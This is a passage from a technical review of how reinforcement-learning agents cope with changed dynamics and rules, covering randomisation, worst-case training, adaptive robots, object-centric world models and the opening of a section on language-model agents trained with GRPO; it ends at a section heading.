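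A change of reward causes the same problem, and a bisimulation encoder then has to be relearned. If two pictures that used to bring the same reward now bring +1 and −1, their target distance in the loss becomes at least 2, and training starts to move their encodings apart.

A soft mask never removes an input completely, but recovering the input can be slow. At a weight of 0.01, an input still reaches the network at a hundredth of its original size. With plain gradient descent, updates to the mask parameter are proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the weight. This factor falls from 0.25 at the start of training to 0.0099 at a weight of 0.01, so, other things being equal, the parameter would change about 25 times more slowly than it did at the start.

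With image augmentation, researchers can prevent some of this harm by not altering features that might matter later. For example, a researcher who expects that a game might later include warning lights can avoid randomising colours, though the agent will then be less protected against recoloured scenery. The methods that learn from rewards don't offer this choice as directly, because they discard whatever was useless in training.

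Information that was useless under the old rules may even include the evidence an agent needs to notice a new one. Half of the irrelevant numbers in Senapati and Hanna's experiments were calculated from the agent's own actions. The mask should suppress these numbers while the rules stay fixed. But if the controls were swapped, an agent would have to compare its actions with what happened next, and those numbers might be its only record of its actions.

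## Training that prepares agents for changed dynamics and rules

An agent that fails on a changed game can usually learn that game if it trains there from the start. Delfosse and colleagues checked this on nine HackAtari variants. They trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, with three runs each, either on the original game or on the variant:

| Variant | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variant | Trained and tested on variant |
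|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |

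In seven of the nine variants, agents trained on the variant outscored agents trained on the original game. The network and training method can therefore handle most of these variants, and the difficulty is in transferring what agents learned from the original game.

Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are exceptions because removing the dangers also removes the points that agents usually learn from. Starting closer to the goal can help. A Kangaroo agent that started on a random floor, still without dangers, learned to reach the joey. Agents can also train on an easy variant first. C51 agents that picked a new action on every frame failed to learn ordinary Freeway in 10 million steps, since random moves rarely carry the chicken across ten lanes. When they trained for 7 million steps with stopped cars and then 3 million with moving traffic, they learned to cross the road and then to avoid cars.

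However, training on a variant produces an agent for that variant. The published scores don't show how the retrained agents would do on the original game. This training also requires someone to know the change in advance. The other approaches are meant to prepare one agent for a range of changes.

### Averaging over many versions of the physics

Dynamics randomisation gives the simulator new physical quantities in each training episode. If ω stands for quantities such as mass and friction, and p is the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy that maximises

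E_{ω∼p} [ J(π; P_ω, r) ],

which is the average score over all the versions the simulator might draw. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Peng and colleagues for this approach. In the basic form, the agent does not receive ω, so it has to find one way of behaving that works well on average.

A policy can score well on average across the training conditions and still do badly in some of them. Suppose a fast driving policy scores 100 with good brakes and 20 with worn ones, while a cautious policy scores 70 with good brakes and 65 with worn ones. If nine in ten training cars have good brakes, the fast policy averages 92 and the cautious one 69.5. Training that maximises the average score therefore favours the fast policy, even though it does much worse when the brakes are worn.

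*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 algorithms under 220 changed conditions, using tests that build on Robust Gymnasium. Its randomised training for three simulated robots that hop, walk or run multiplied gravity, body proportions and motor strength by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The tests then changed one quantity at a time by 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, so only the 10 per cent changes stayed within the training range.

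Across all tasks, 14 robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than six standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. The two groups build on different learning algorithms, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of robust training. One family of robust methods beat the standard methods by 9.8 points but its own base algorithm by only 2.5. Methods that train in altered environments, a group that includes randomisation, beat their own base algorithms by 6.6 points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 to 9.6.

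Randomisation can also work well outside the range used in training. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions, each with one quantity outside that range. Friction on the robot, for example, varied between 0.8 and 1.25 in training and was 0.4 or 1.8 in testing. PPO with randomisation opened the drawer about as reliably as the best method, which succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. Despite the similar success rates, PPO exceeded a limit on strain at the arm's joints in every episode, whereas the best method, which trained with that limit as a constraint, stayed within it in 84 per cent of episodes.

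An agent can struggle more with a kind of change absent from its training than with a larger change of a familiar kind. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents DROCO, a method that learns from recorded data. Under mild changes to a robot's body shape, DROCO's performance fell by 42.1 per cent, while two competing methods lost 62.4 and 78.9 per cent. DROCO coped better with changes to how the joints move. The paper attributes its difficulty with body shape to the data, which contained no altered body shapes.

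### When noise-free training worked better

Randomisation is based on the idea that agents should practise under conditions like those they will face. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases where practising under such conditions was the worse choice. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors, without wind.

The researchers wrote small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and made 60 variants. Most of their agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two older algorithms that here store a separate value for each action in each state instead of using a neural network. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and they averaged the results over 500 agents.

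To add noise, they calculated the probability p_ij of moving from state i to state j after an action, added a random number δ_ij and rescaled:

(|S| p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σ_j δ_ij),

where |S| is the number of states. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. This makes normally impossible moves possible, so a ghost might jump across the maze. If negative probabilities count as zero, about 4 per cent of steps end in a normally impossible state at the low noise level and about 17 per cent at the high one.

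In one PacMan maze, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. This held at both noise levels, with both algorithms and with two ways of exploring. The same happened in some variants of Pong and Breakout. It also happened with a more meaningful change, when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones. Bono and colleagues report a similar result for two kinds of opponent in Pong, but their text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which opponent the agents trained against.

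The effect did not occur in every case, and how similarly the two groups of agents explored helps predict where it did. Noise-free training tended to do as well or better when both groups had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, while training in the noisy game tended to do better when their experience differed more. The rank correlations were modest, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong.

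Noise probably slows learning. If an agent compares two actions by trying each n times, and outcomes have standard deviation σ, the estimated difference between the actions has a standard error of σ√(2/n). When the noise doubles, the agent therefore needs four times as many tries for the same precision. Agents that store a separate value for each state are slowed further, because noise scatters their experience over more states and they can't apply what they learn in one state to another. Given unlimited experience in a fixed game and suitable settings, Q-learning finds the best policy for that game, so the effect concerns what agents learn from limited practice.

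This result is a reason to check whether variation harms training before adding it, but it is weak evidence against randomisation in general. The random jumps probably don't change how to play well by much, whereas a robot that becomes 40 per cent heavier may need to move differently. Neural networks can also generalise between similar states. Bono and colleagues report some DQN results in a supplement but still list deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

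In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that training with disturbances helped agents in simulated robot tests. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of PPO agents that control a running robot. Scores dropped faster when the noise appeared only in testing than when it was also present in training. Noisy actions change the dynamics, so this comparison is close to the one in the PacMan experiments, but the result is the opposite.

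The two results are compatible if agents learn the basics in a calm environment and encounter variation later. The Freeway agents that learned to cross a road of stopped cars before facing traffic followed this order.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training replaces the average with a minimum. It looks for the policy that achieves

max_π min_{P∈𝒫} J(π; P, r),

where 𝒫 is a set of dynamics that the designers want the agent to withstand. By this standard, the cautious driver with a worst score of 65 beats the fast one with a worst score of 20, however rare worn brakes are.

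One way to train for this is to change the formula for the learning target. RFQI, which learns from recorded data and is included in the library by Chen and colleagues, calculates each target as if the next step went as badly as the set allows. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and leads with probability 0.9 to a situation worth 10 and with probability 0.1 to one worth 0. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. If up to 0.3 of the probability may shift to the bad outcome, the robust target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, and an action whose target falls less under such a shift may then rank higher.

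Another way to prepare an agent for changed dynamics is to train it against an adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method, the adversary is a second agent that pushes the robot with limited force and earns more reward the less the robot earns. The two agents take turns learning. In the hopping task, the adversary can push the robot's foot with up to 5 newtons. It learns when the robot is easiest to topple, whereas random pushes would often come when the robot is stable.

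A strong adversary can also prevent the agent from learning. In a racing task, Chen and colleagues introduced one version of the adversary only after the first 300,000 of 2 million steps. After that, it applied no force half the time, and the driver received five rounds of updates for every round the adversary received.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, explain that an agent has nothing to learn from if a change stops it from earning any reward. They studied Overcooked, a game in which two characters make and serve soup, and changed only the starting position, for example by placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter. This is closest to a layout change, because the dynamics and rewards stay the same. Even so, well-chosen changes greatly reduced agents' rewards. Wang and Liu say that the agents mostly lost their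 ability to play and seldom pursued a wrong goal, unlike the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

Wang and Liu train the agent in two stages. It first learns by imitation to act in the altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original, which gives it some chance of earning rewards. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary and altered starts. The imitation is deliberately loose, because copying the old behaviour exactly would teach the agent to ignore the new objects. To loosen it, Wang and Liu divide the network's raw action scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. For two actions with scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent with T = 1, but 62 and 38 per cent with T = 4. Wang and Liu report that the method made agents much more robust to such changes and even improved their play in the original kitchen.

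The worst-case objective does not protect against dynamics outside 𝒫, and an agent can still struggle with changes it has practised. Gu and colleagues trained and tested OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, on a four-legged robot with varying gravity and wind, and on a hopping robot whose torso and foot changed length. OMPO did markedly worse on these tasks than on unchanging versions of them. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since even the best possible policy might do worse in a strong wind.

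Combined disturbances are harder still. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method that learns by acting and the strongest that learns from recorded data against several disturbances at once. In the hopping task, these included altered friction and mass, pushes, motor noise and delayed actions. Both methods fell below half their normal score. However, both were designed mainly for disturbed observations, so the test doesn't show how randomisation or RARL would have done.

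### Estimating the physics from recent movement

Randomisation and worst-case training usually produce a single policy that compromises across all conditions. An agent could do better if it knew which conditions it was in. A legged robot has no sensor for ground friction, but it can estimate friction by comparing the movement it commanded with the movement that followed.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this idea to develop Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), a method for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms.

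In the first stage, the robot trains in simulation and receives information that it won't have in the real world. A list e of 17 numbers gives the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. One network, μ, compresses this list into eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy receives z, the robot's joint positions and other readings, and its own previous action. PPO trains both networks together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, so z comes to contain the information about the physics that the policy needs. The simulator makes the loads, friction and motor strengths more difficult as training progresses, so that the robot learns the basics first.

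In the second stage, the policy stays fixed and a third network, φ, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement. The simulator knows the right answer, so this is ordinary supervised learning with the loss

‖φ(recent states and actions) − μ(e)‖².

During this stage, the robot walks using φ's estimates of z, which are poor at first. If it used the correct z instead, φ would be trained only on smooth walking and wouldn't learn to recognise the physics during a stumble.

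On the real robot, φ updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second. The estimate does not have to identify the cause of a problem. For example, when a joint moves less than commanded, φ need not distinguish a heavy load from a weak motor if both call for the same correction.

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with several alternatives, using three training runs and 1,000 episodes per run:

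| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Dynamics randomisation, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical numbers instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA's policy without φ | 52.1% |
| Adjusting z after practice runs in the new conditions | 41.7% |

RMA's 11-point lead over randomisation is good evidence that estimating the conditions helps. Better estimates could add less than three points, since a policy that knew the true conditions (first row) scored only that much higher. That policy still failed almost a quarter of the time, so most of the remaining failures have another cause. The method in the last row did poorly partly because the conditions kept changing during a test episode and it adapted too slowly to keep up.

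The test conditions went slightly beyond those in training. For instance, the maximum load was 7 kilograms instead of 6, and the maximum motor strength was 1.22 times normal instead of 1.10. If the simulator drew each value evenly and independently, at least nine in ten sets of test conditions included a value outside the training range, though usually not far outside it.

The real robot handled conditions further outside its training. It carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the training maximum, with a high success rate. With plastic on its feet, it crossed an oily patch in 90 per cent of runs. It walked down hiking-trail stairs in 70 per cent of runs, though it had never trained on stairs. Both percentages come from few trials. The robot had no camera, and sudden drops could still make it fall.

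### Learning a new task during play

The designers of RMA decided in advance which quantities might vary. Meta-reinforcement learning leaves more of this to training. The agent plays many different tasks with a policy that has a memory, and training maximises its total reward in each, including what it loses while finding out how the task works:

E_{task∼p} [ Σ_t r_t ], where each action comes from π(a_t | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, o_t).

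RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an early version of what researchers now often call in-context reinforcement learning. Its recurrent network receives its previous action and reward along with each observation, and keeps its memory across episodes of the same task. The network's weights do not change during play, so everything the agent learns about a new task is in its memory. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA applied the idea on a much larger scale, with a transformer as memory and a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. In some tasks, objects changed into other objects when they touched, according to rules the agent had to discover. AdA could solve new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people.

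The corridor experiment with swapped controls, where a DQN agent did much better with memory, is a small example of the same approach.

A policy that is given its history may not learn to use it well. Kumar and colleagues say that when they trained a single network directly on the robot's past states and actions, the robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, which is one reason they trained RMA in two stages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ATLA-SA-PPO, which had a memory of 100 steps, did best against disturbed observations and actions. But it was also trained against an adversary and for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, so its memory may not explain the result.

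### When a bonus becomes a penalty

Most of the experiments above change a quantity, such as mass or friction, and the old behaviour often remains partly useful after such a change. Changing a rule can make that behaviour harmful.

One of Chen and colleagues' maze tests shows how the first can turn into the second. It rotates the agent's commands, so the agent moves at an angle θ to the direction it chose. If the agent aims straight at its goal, its progress is proportional to cos θ. About a third of each movement is useful at 70 degrees and none is at 90. At 180 degrees, where every control is reversed, each step takes the agent further away. Chen and colleagues tested rotations of up to 90 degrees but included the results in broader averages.

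A policy normally doesn't receive its rewards as an input, so if only the rewards change, a fixed policy will usually act as before. For this reason, Chen and colleagues apply their reward changes during training and test the agents on the normal task. This measures how well an agent learns from faulty feedback, not whether it copes with a new goal.

A toy game shows how the training objectives differ. Each game contains ten stars, which the agent can collect or leave. Collecting a star adds 1 point in 70 per cent of games and subtracts 1 point in the rest. The stars look the same in all games.

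| Training | Learned behaviour | Bonus game | Penalty game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus games only | Collects every star | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Average over both, no memory | Collects every star | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Worst case over both | Leaves every star | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both, with memory of rewards | Collects one star, then decides | 10 | −1 | 6.7 |

Randomising the value of the stars makes no difference to the agent without memory. The worst-case agent avoids losses by giving up all the points. Memory would not help it, because testing a star risks a score of −1, and it does best under the worst-case objective by never testing one. RMA would also fail, because its estimate comes only from states and actions, which are the same in both games until the agent behaves differently.

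The agent with memory does best, but only on changes like those in its training. Suppose there are ten stars, and the first five the agent collects add a point each, while the other five subtract one each. An agent that tests one star and then collects the rest would finish with 0 points. If it kept checking its rewards, it could stop after the first loss with 4 points, but nothing in training rewarded it for checking again.

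Experiments with changed rewards mostly involve retraining. For example, players normally earn points in Seaquest by shooting enemies, but in the HackAtari experiments, a language model wrote a new reward for rescuing divers. PPO agents trained on that reward learned the new goal without having to notice a change during play.

JAXtari would make a stronger test practical for Atari games. Its modifications can turn bonuses into penalties. Delfosse and colleagues suggest varying the dynamics widely during training, which takes no extra simulation time, but their own robustness tests use agents trained only on unmodified games. A useful next experiment would be to train agents with memory on many modifications of a game, with rewards included in their input, and then test them on a new rule that reverses one of those rewards.

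## Agents that learn how objects interact

Agents trained on many versions of a game store everything they have learned in one network, and nobody can identify the part that deals with gravity or the value of a star. A different approach is to learn a world model built from objects, with a separate rule for how each object moves and what affects it. The agent then chooses actions by predicting their consequences under those rules. If the game changes, the agent should in principle need to revise only the affected rules.

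In such a model, the dynamics split into one factor per object:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | pa₁, a) × P₂(s₂′ | pa₂, a) × …,

where s₁′ is the next state of object 1 and pa₁ stands for the current states of everything that influences it. In Pong, the player's paddle depends on the joystick, the opponent's paddle depends on the ball, and the ball depends on any paddle it touches. The Lazy Enemy changes only the opponent's factor. An agent that planned its returns with the ball's factor would still return the ball, even if it was wrong about what the opponent would do next. If the joystick's up and down were swapped, the agent would have to correct the factor for its own paddle, but it could then plan with the new version at once. A pixel policy would have to relearn its moves in every situation.

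*Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) applied this idea to world models learned from images, identifying which mechanisms had changed and updating only those. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, compare this to driving in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, where drivers have to change their position on the road but still stop at red lights. Other changes are broader, such as lower gravity, which affects everything that falls. A model can adapt to that with a single update only if it uses the same rule for all falling objects.

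### Schema Networks and Breakout

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early agent of this kind for Breakout. Its knowledge consists of schemas, which are local rules of cause and effect. Each schema predicts one result when all its preconditions hold. For example, a schema could predict a point when the ball touches a brick of a certain colour. Several schemas can predict the same result, and only one of them has to apply.

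To learn the schemas, the program looks for a set that makes

(share of wrong predictions) + C × (number of preconditions)

as small as possible, where C sets the price of complexity. If the ball's speed has no effect on the points for a brick, a schema that includes speed predicts no better than one without it and costs more, so the simpler schema wins. To choose its moves, the agent finds the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the schemas to the actions that would bring it about. It then checks which penalties it can avoid along the way.

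Kansky and colleagues compared this agent with A3C, a neural-network method from 2016 that learns a policy without a world model. Neither received further training on the variations:

| Breakout variation | A3C, image | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
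| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Penalty bricks all on one side | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

For the last row, both agents had trained with penalty bricks in random places. In the middle column, A3C also received object information and still did much worse, so that information alone did not close the gap. It is less clear how much the changes lowered A3C's score, because Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on the standard game and trained it for only 200,000 frames.

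Most of these variations change the layout or the number of objects. Kansky and colleagues describe the dynamics as the same throughout, although making bricks reappear is, strictly speaking, a small rule change. Aiming the ball at the bricks still works after that change. None of the tests made a learned schema harmful, for instance by swapping which colours bring points and which bring penalties.

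The learning procedure might also handle such a change poorly. Each round of learning uses only cases where the existing schemas predict nothing, so it can add a missing cause but has no step for removing a schema that has become false. The procedure also requires data without contradictions, and mixing gameplay from before and after a rule change would introduce them, because the same situation would lead to different results.

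Kansky and colleagues assumed that a vision system would find the objects, and they gave the agent labelled parts of the ball, paddle, walls and bricks. The game was also deterministic, with nothing hidden from view.

### FIOC-WM: from pixels to a graph of interactions

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, a world model that finds the objects in an image itself. A pretrained vision network processes the image, and slot attention divides the network's output into objects. The model then splits each object's description into variables that change, such as position and speed, and variables that stay constant, such as colour and shape.

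An interaction graph records which objects are affecting each other at each moment. Leaving out random noise, the changing variables d of object i follow

d_i′ = f_self(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ_j f_inter(d_i, d_j, c_j),

where c stands for the constant variables and the sum covers only the objects that are currently interacting with i. A kettle on a counter follows f_self alone until the robot's arm touches it, which adds a term to the sum.

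The policy has two levels. The upper level chooses which objects should interact next, for example the arm with the kettle, then the kettle with the stove. The lower level finds the movements that produce each interaction. In most environments, the world model was trained on 2,000 episodes recorded by agents trained with DreamerV3.

The generalisation tests used simulated robots. The table gives success rates, with EIT as an object-centric method that has no world model:

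| Test | FIOC-WM | EIT | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours, pushing and switching | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| New colour and size, grasping a peach | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| More objects, pushing | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| More objects in new colours, filling a basket | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| New combination, pushing and switching | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
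| New sequence of kitchen tasks | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

FIOC-WM led in five of these six tests, though the paper's text describes it as ahead in all generalisation tasks. The peach, basket and kitchen tests were not zero-shot, because agents were given 5 to 10 per cent of the original number of training steps to adjust.

In a separate test, agents trained with three objects had to handle eight. FIOC-WM's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70, EIT's from 0.94 to 0.62 and DreamerV3's from 0.96 to 0.44. EIT also accounts for interactions between objects but has no world model, and it still had much of FIOC-WM's advantage over DreamerV3. Treating the scene as a set of interacting objects may therefore explain more of the gain than learning to predict what those objects will do.

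When the researchers replaced FIOC-WM's interaction graph with one in which every object always affects every other, success in the basket task fell by 0.18. Success on the original task fell by the same amount, which suggests that the graph helps agents learn in general rather than specifically helping them generalise.

The tests changed colours, sizes, numbers of objects or combinations of skills. None deliberately changed the dynamics, although a larger peach may need a different grip. By default, the world model stays fixed while the agent learns its policy. Letting the model update during this stage made little difference, with success rates across 15 tasks changing by between −0.08 and +0.04. A small difference is expected when the dynamics stay the same, so this result doesn't show whether the model could revise a rule that had become false.

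Invisible changes would be especially difficult for the model. It takes its constant variables from images, so a block that became heavier but looked the same would probably get the same description as before.

### A good picture of the objects, but a poor grip

A model can describe objects well and still be a poor basis for choosing actions. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) expected that describing each object separately would help policies handle new combinations of features. Their model, DLPWM, learns without labels and represents each object by its position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance.

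The objects came in nine combinations of three shapes and three colours. The model trained on seven and then reconstructed images of the other two. Its visual error was 0.064, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3. When predicting future images of these two kinds of object, both models had an error of 0.118.

The policies were less successful. Ferraro and colleagues trained them to lift a cube. The policies learned to reach it but had trouble grasping and lifting it, and they did worse than DreamerV3's. The experiment used only two training runs per method. It also tested the policies only on the cube, so it doesn't show how they would handle the two unseen combinations.

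To look for the cause, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The object's position, scale and appearance variables should not have changed before contact, but they began to drift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was only close. A policy that relies on those variables then receives false information just as it needs to close the gripper. This is a plausible explanation. The researchers suggest giving the policy a running average of each object's variables alongside the raw values, but they did not test a fix.

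Object-based world models do not always fail this way. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trained an agent called ObjectZero on a similar block-lifting task. It did slightly better than DreamerV3 and about as well as EfficientZeroV2, the method it builds on, which treats the image as a whole. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent scored higher and learned faster than earlier agents on tasks with many objects. They use "causality" to mean which object descriptions influence a decision, not what would happen if someone intervened. Neither paper's main results concern changed rules.

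A low average prediction error can also hide poor predictions for the objects that move, which matter most. If a robot nudges one block out of eight, a model can predict the other seven exactly and still be useless for planning the nudge. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) presents a model that first predicts which objects will move and then predicts a movement only for those. It was 2.5 to 4.6 times more accurate overall than a model that predicts every object's next state from scratch, but the advantage came from the objects that stayed still. On objects that moved, it did no better than predicting that nothing would change.

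### Revising one part after the dynamics change

Lei and colleagues test the original idea more directly with SPARTAN, a transformer that predicts each object's next state. It can use information from another object only through a connection that it switches on for that step. Training minimizes the number of connections while keeping the prediction error at or below that of a fully connected model.

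Lei and colleagues trained the model on altered versions of Pong and of CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, walls and cannons. In one version of Pong, the ball slows down in the middle of the screen. The model received a number identifying each version but had to learn which objects the change affected. It stores what it learns about each version in a separate vector called the intervention token. Connections from this token to the objects also count towards the total, so training favours explanations in which a change affects few objects.

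On ordinary predictions in Pong, SPARTAN and a standard transformer had similar errors, 8.60 and 8.83. But SPARTAN's map of which objects influence which differed from the true map by an average of 1.5 connections, compared with 6.4 for the transformer's. Two models can therefore predict a familiar game about equally well even if one represents the causes of events much less accurately.

SPARTAN adapts to a changed game by adjusting only a new intervention token and keeping the rest of the network fixed. With just five recorded trajectories, it predicted better than the other models. In versions like those from training, it often predicted as well as if it had been given the version's number. It also had the lowest errors when two familiar changes to Pong occurred together.

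This is good evidence that an object-based model can adapt by revising a small part of itself. However, the researchers supplied the outlines of the objects and had already trained the model on a range of altered games, much as the walking robot in the RMA experiments was trained with different loads and surfaces. Lei and colleagues say that wholly new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, may have no suitable token. They measured only the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have played better.

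### World models written as equations

If the model consists of readable rules, a person can inspect and correct it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a tool meant to recover the rules of Atari games. COMET uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

COMET first matches each object's properties to bytes in the console's memory. It might find that the ball's height equals a certain byte minus 14. It then looks for a formula that updates that byte, such as adding a second byte at every step, and then for a formula that updates the second byte. Finally, a language model labels the variables. In this example, it identified the second byte as the ball's vertical speed.

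COMET learned each model from one game of about 8,000 steps, played by a person. In Freeway, it correctly found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame. In Pong, it recovered the ball's speed but also produced a false rule, in which the opponent's paddle takes its speed from the ball. The real program compares the heights of the paddle and the ball and moves the paddle towards the ball. That rule is more complicated, and the paddle's speed nearly always matches the ball's, so the search selected the simpler formula.

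This is the same correlation that misled the pixel agents. Against the Lazy Enemy, the false rule would predict that the paddle moves when it is standing still. Richens and Everitt proved that agents able to withstand enough changes must have learned a causal model, but a model that fits one unchanged game may still get the causes wrong.

Changing the ball's speed directly and watching the paddle would reveal the error. Dillies and colleagues checked their results by making such interventions by hand, and they plan to build them into COMET. They did not train an agent with the extracted models or test the models on a changed game. The method also needs access to the game's memory.

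### Kintsugi: repairing a policy one rule at a time

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy readable. An ordinary program chooses each action by looking up rules in a knowledge base, which holds facts about objects, the conditions and effects of actions, and plans for different goals. After a set of games, a language model reads the records, decides which kind of knowledge caused a failure and proposes an edit. The model does not help choose actions during play.

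The agent might reach a cabinet with the right object but keep trying to put the object inside while the door is closed. The repair adds a rule to open a closed container at the destination first. The program checks that the edit is well formed, then tests it on the games with the fault and on a protected set of games. It accepts the edit only if the edit raises the success rate or improves another measure chosen in advance in the games with the fault, and does no harm in the protected set. An accepted edit takes effect at once, whereas the SCoBots described earlier have to train again after a person deletes a concept.

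Cao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With no task rules, the system solved none of the 134 games. Eight edits taught it to fetch and place objects, which raised the number solved to 41. Two more edits, for using lamps, raised it to 59, and another three, for cleaning, heating and cooling, raised it to all 134. Performance did not drop on any group of games the system had already solved.

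The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would play new games, because it chose its edits using the same 134 games. Cao and colleagues say that the result does not show open-ended generalisation. The method needs an interface that supplies the objects' states and the available actions.

All these repairs added missing knowledge rather than responding to a changed rule. A rule change might still need only a small edit. If the microwave stopped heating food and the oven started to, correcting the one fact about which appliance heats things could be enough. But the protected games would have to follow the new rules too. Otherwise, the correct edit would make the system fail games it used to win, and the check would reject it.

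### Who notices the change

Even if a change requires only one revision, something has to start that revision and supply the data for it:

| Method | What starts an update | Data used | Tested on changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema Networks | Nothing in the zero-shot tests | None after training | Only reappearing bricks |
| FIOC-WM | Researchers start further training | None to 1 million steps | No |
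| SPARTAN | Researchers supply new recordings | 5 trajectories | Yes, for predictions only |
| COMET | A person runs the search | About 8,000 steps for the original game | No |
| Kintsugi | Failed games | 1,474 games in one run, starting from no task rules | No |

The Kintsugi figure comes from a run with a weaker language model, which played all 134 games 11 times. Each game allowed up to 50 actions, so the run took at most 73,700 actions.

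Kintsugi comes closest to detecting a problem by itself, but it reacts to failure, so it could miss a change that makes a game easier or opens a better strategy. A world model gives an earlier signal because its predictions go wrong as soon as an affected object moves. If the model usually predicts the ball's position to within 2 pixels and then misses by 12 several times in a row, the rule governing the ball has probably changed, and the agent could notice this before losing a point.

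This works only if the agent perceives objects reliably. In DLPWM, an object's estimated position drifted when the robot's arm came near. In the model's estimates, this drift closely resembles an object starting to move by itself, but revising the rule for the object's movement would be wrong because the error is in perception.

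## Language-model agents when the rules change

An agent that works through text doesn't have to find objects in an image. When it lists the files in a folder, it receives their names, with no lighting, background or camera angle to interfere. Testing such agents therefore helps show whether clean, abstract input is enough for an agent to cope with changed rules.

A language-model agent combines a large language model with a harness. The model has learned to predict text from a vast range of documents, and the harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the results. The model's input usually includes the whole episode so far.

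### Training a language model to act

Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning, a stage called post-training. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, describe a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task many times, and attempt i receives one score R_i, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every action in that attempt then gets the same credit:

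A_i = (R_i − mean of all scores) / (standard deviation of all scores).

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every action in a failed one gets −0.58, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the command that solved the task. Training then makes actions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, using a clipping rule like PPO's.

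### How AGNI breaks a working plan

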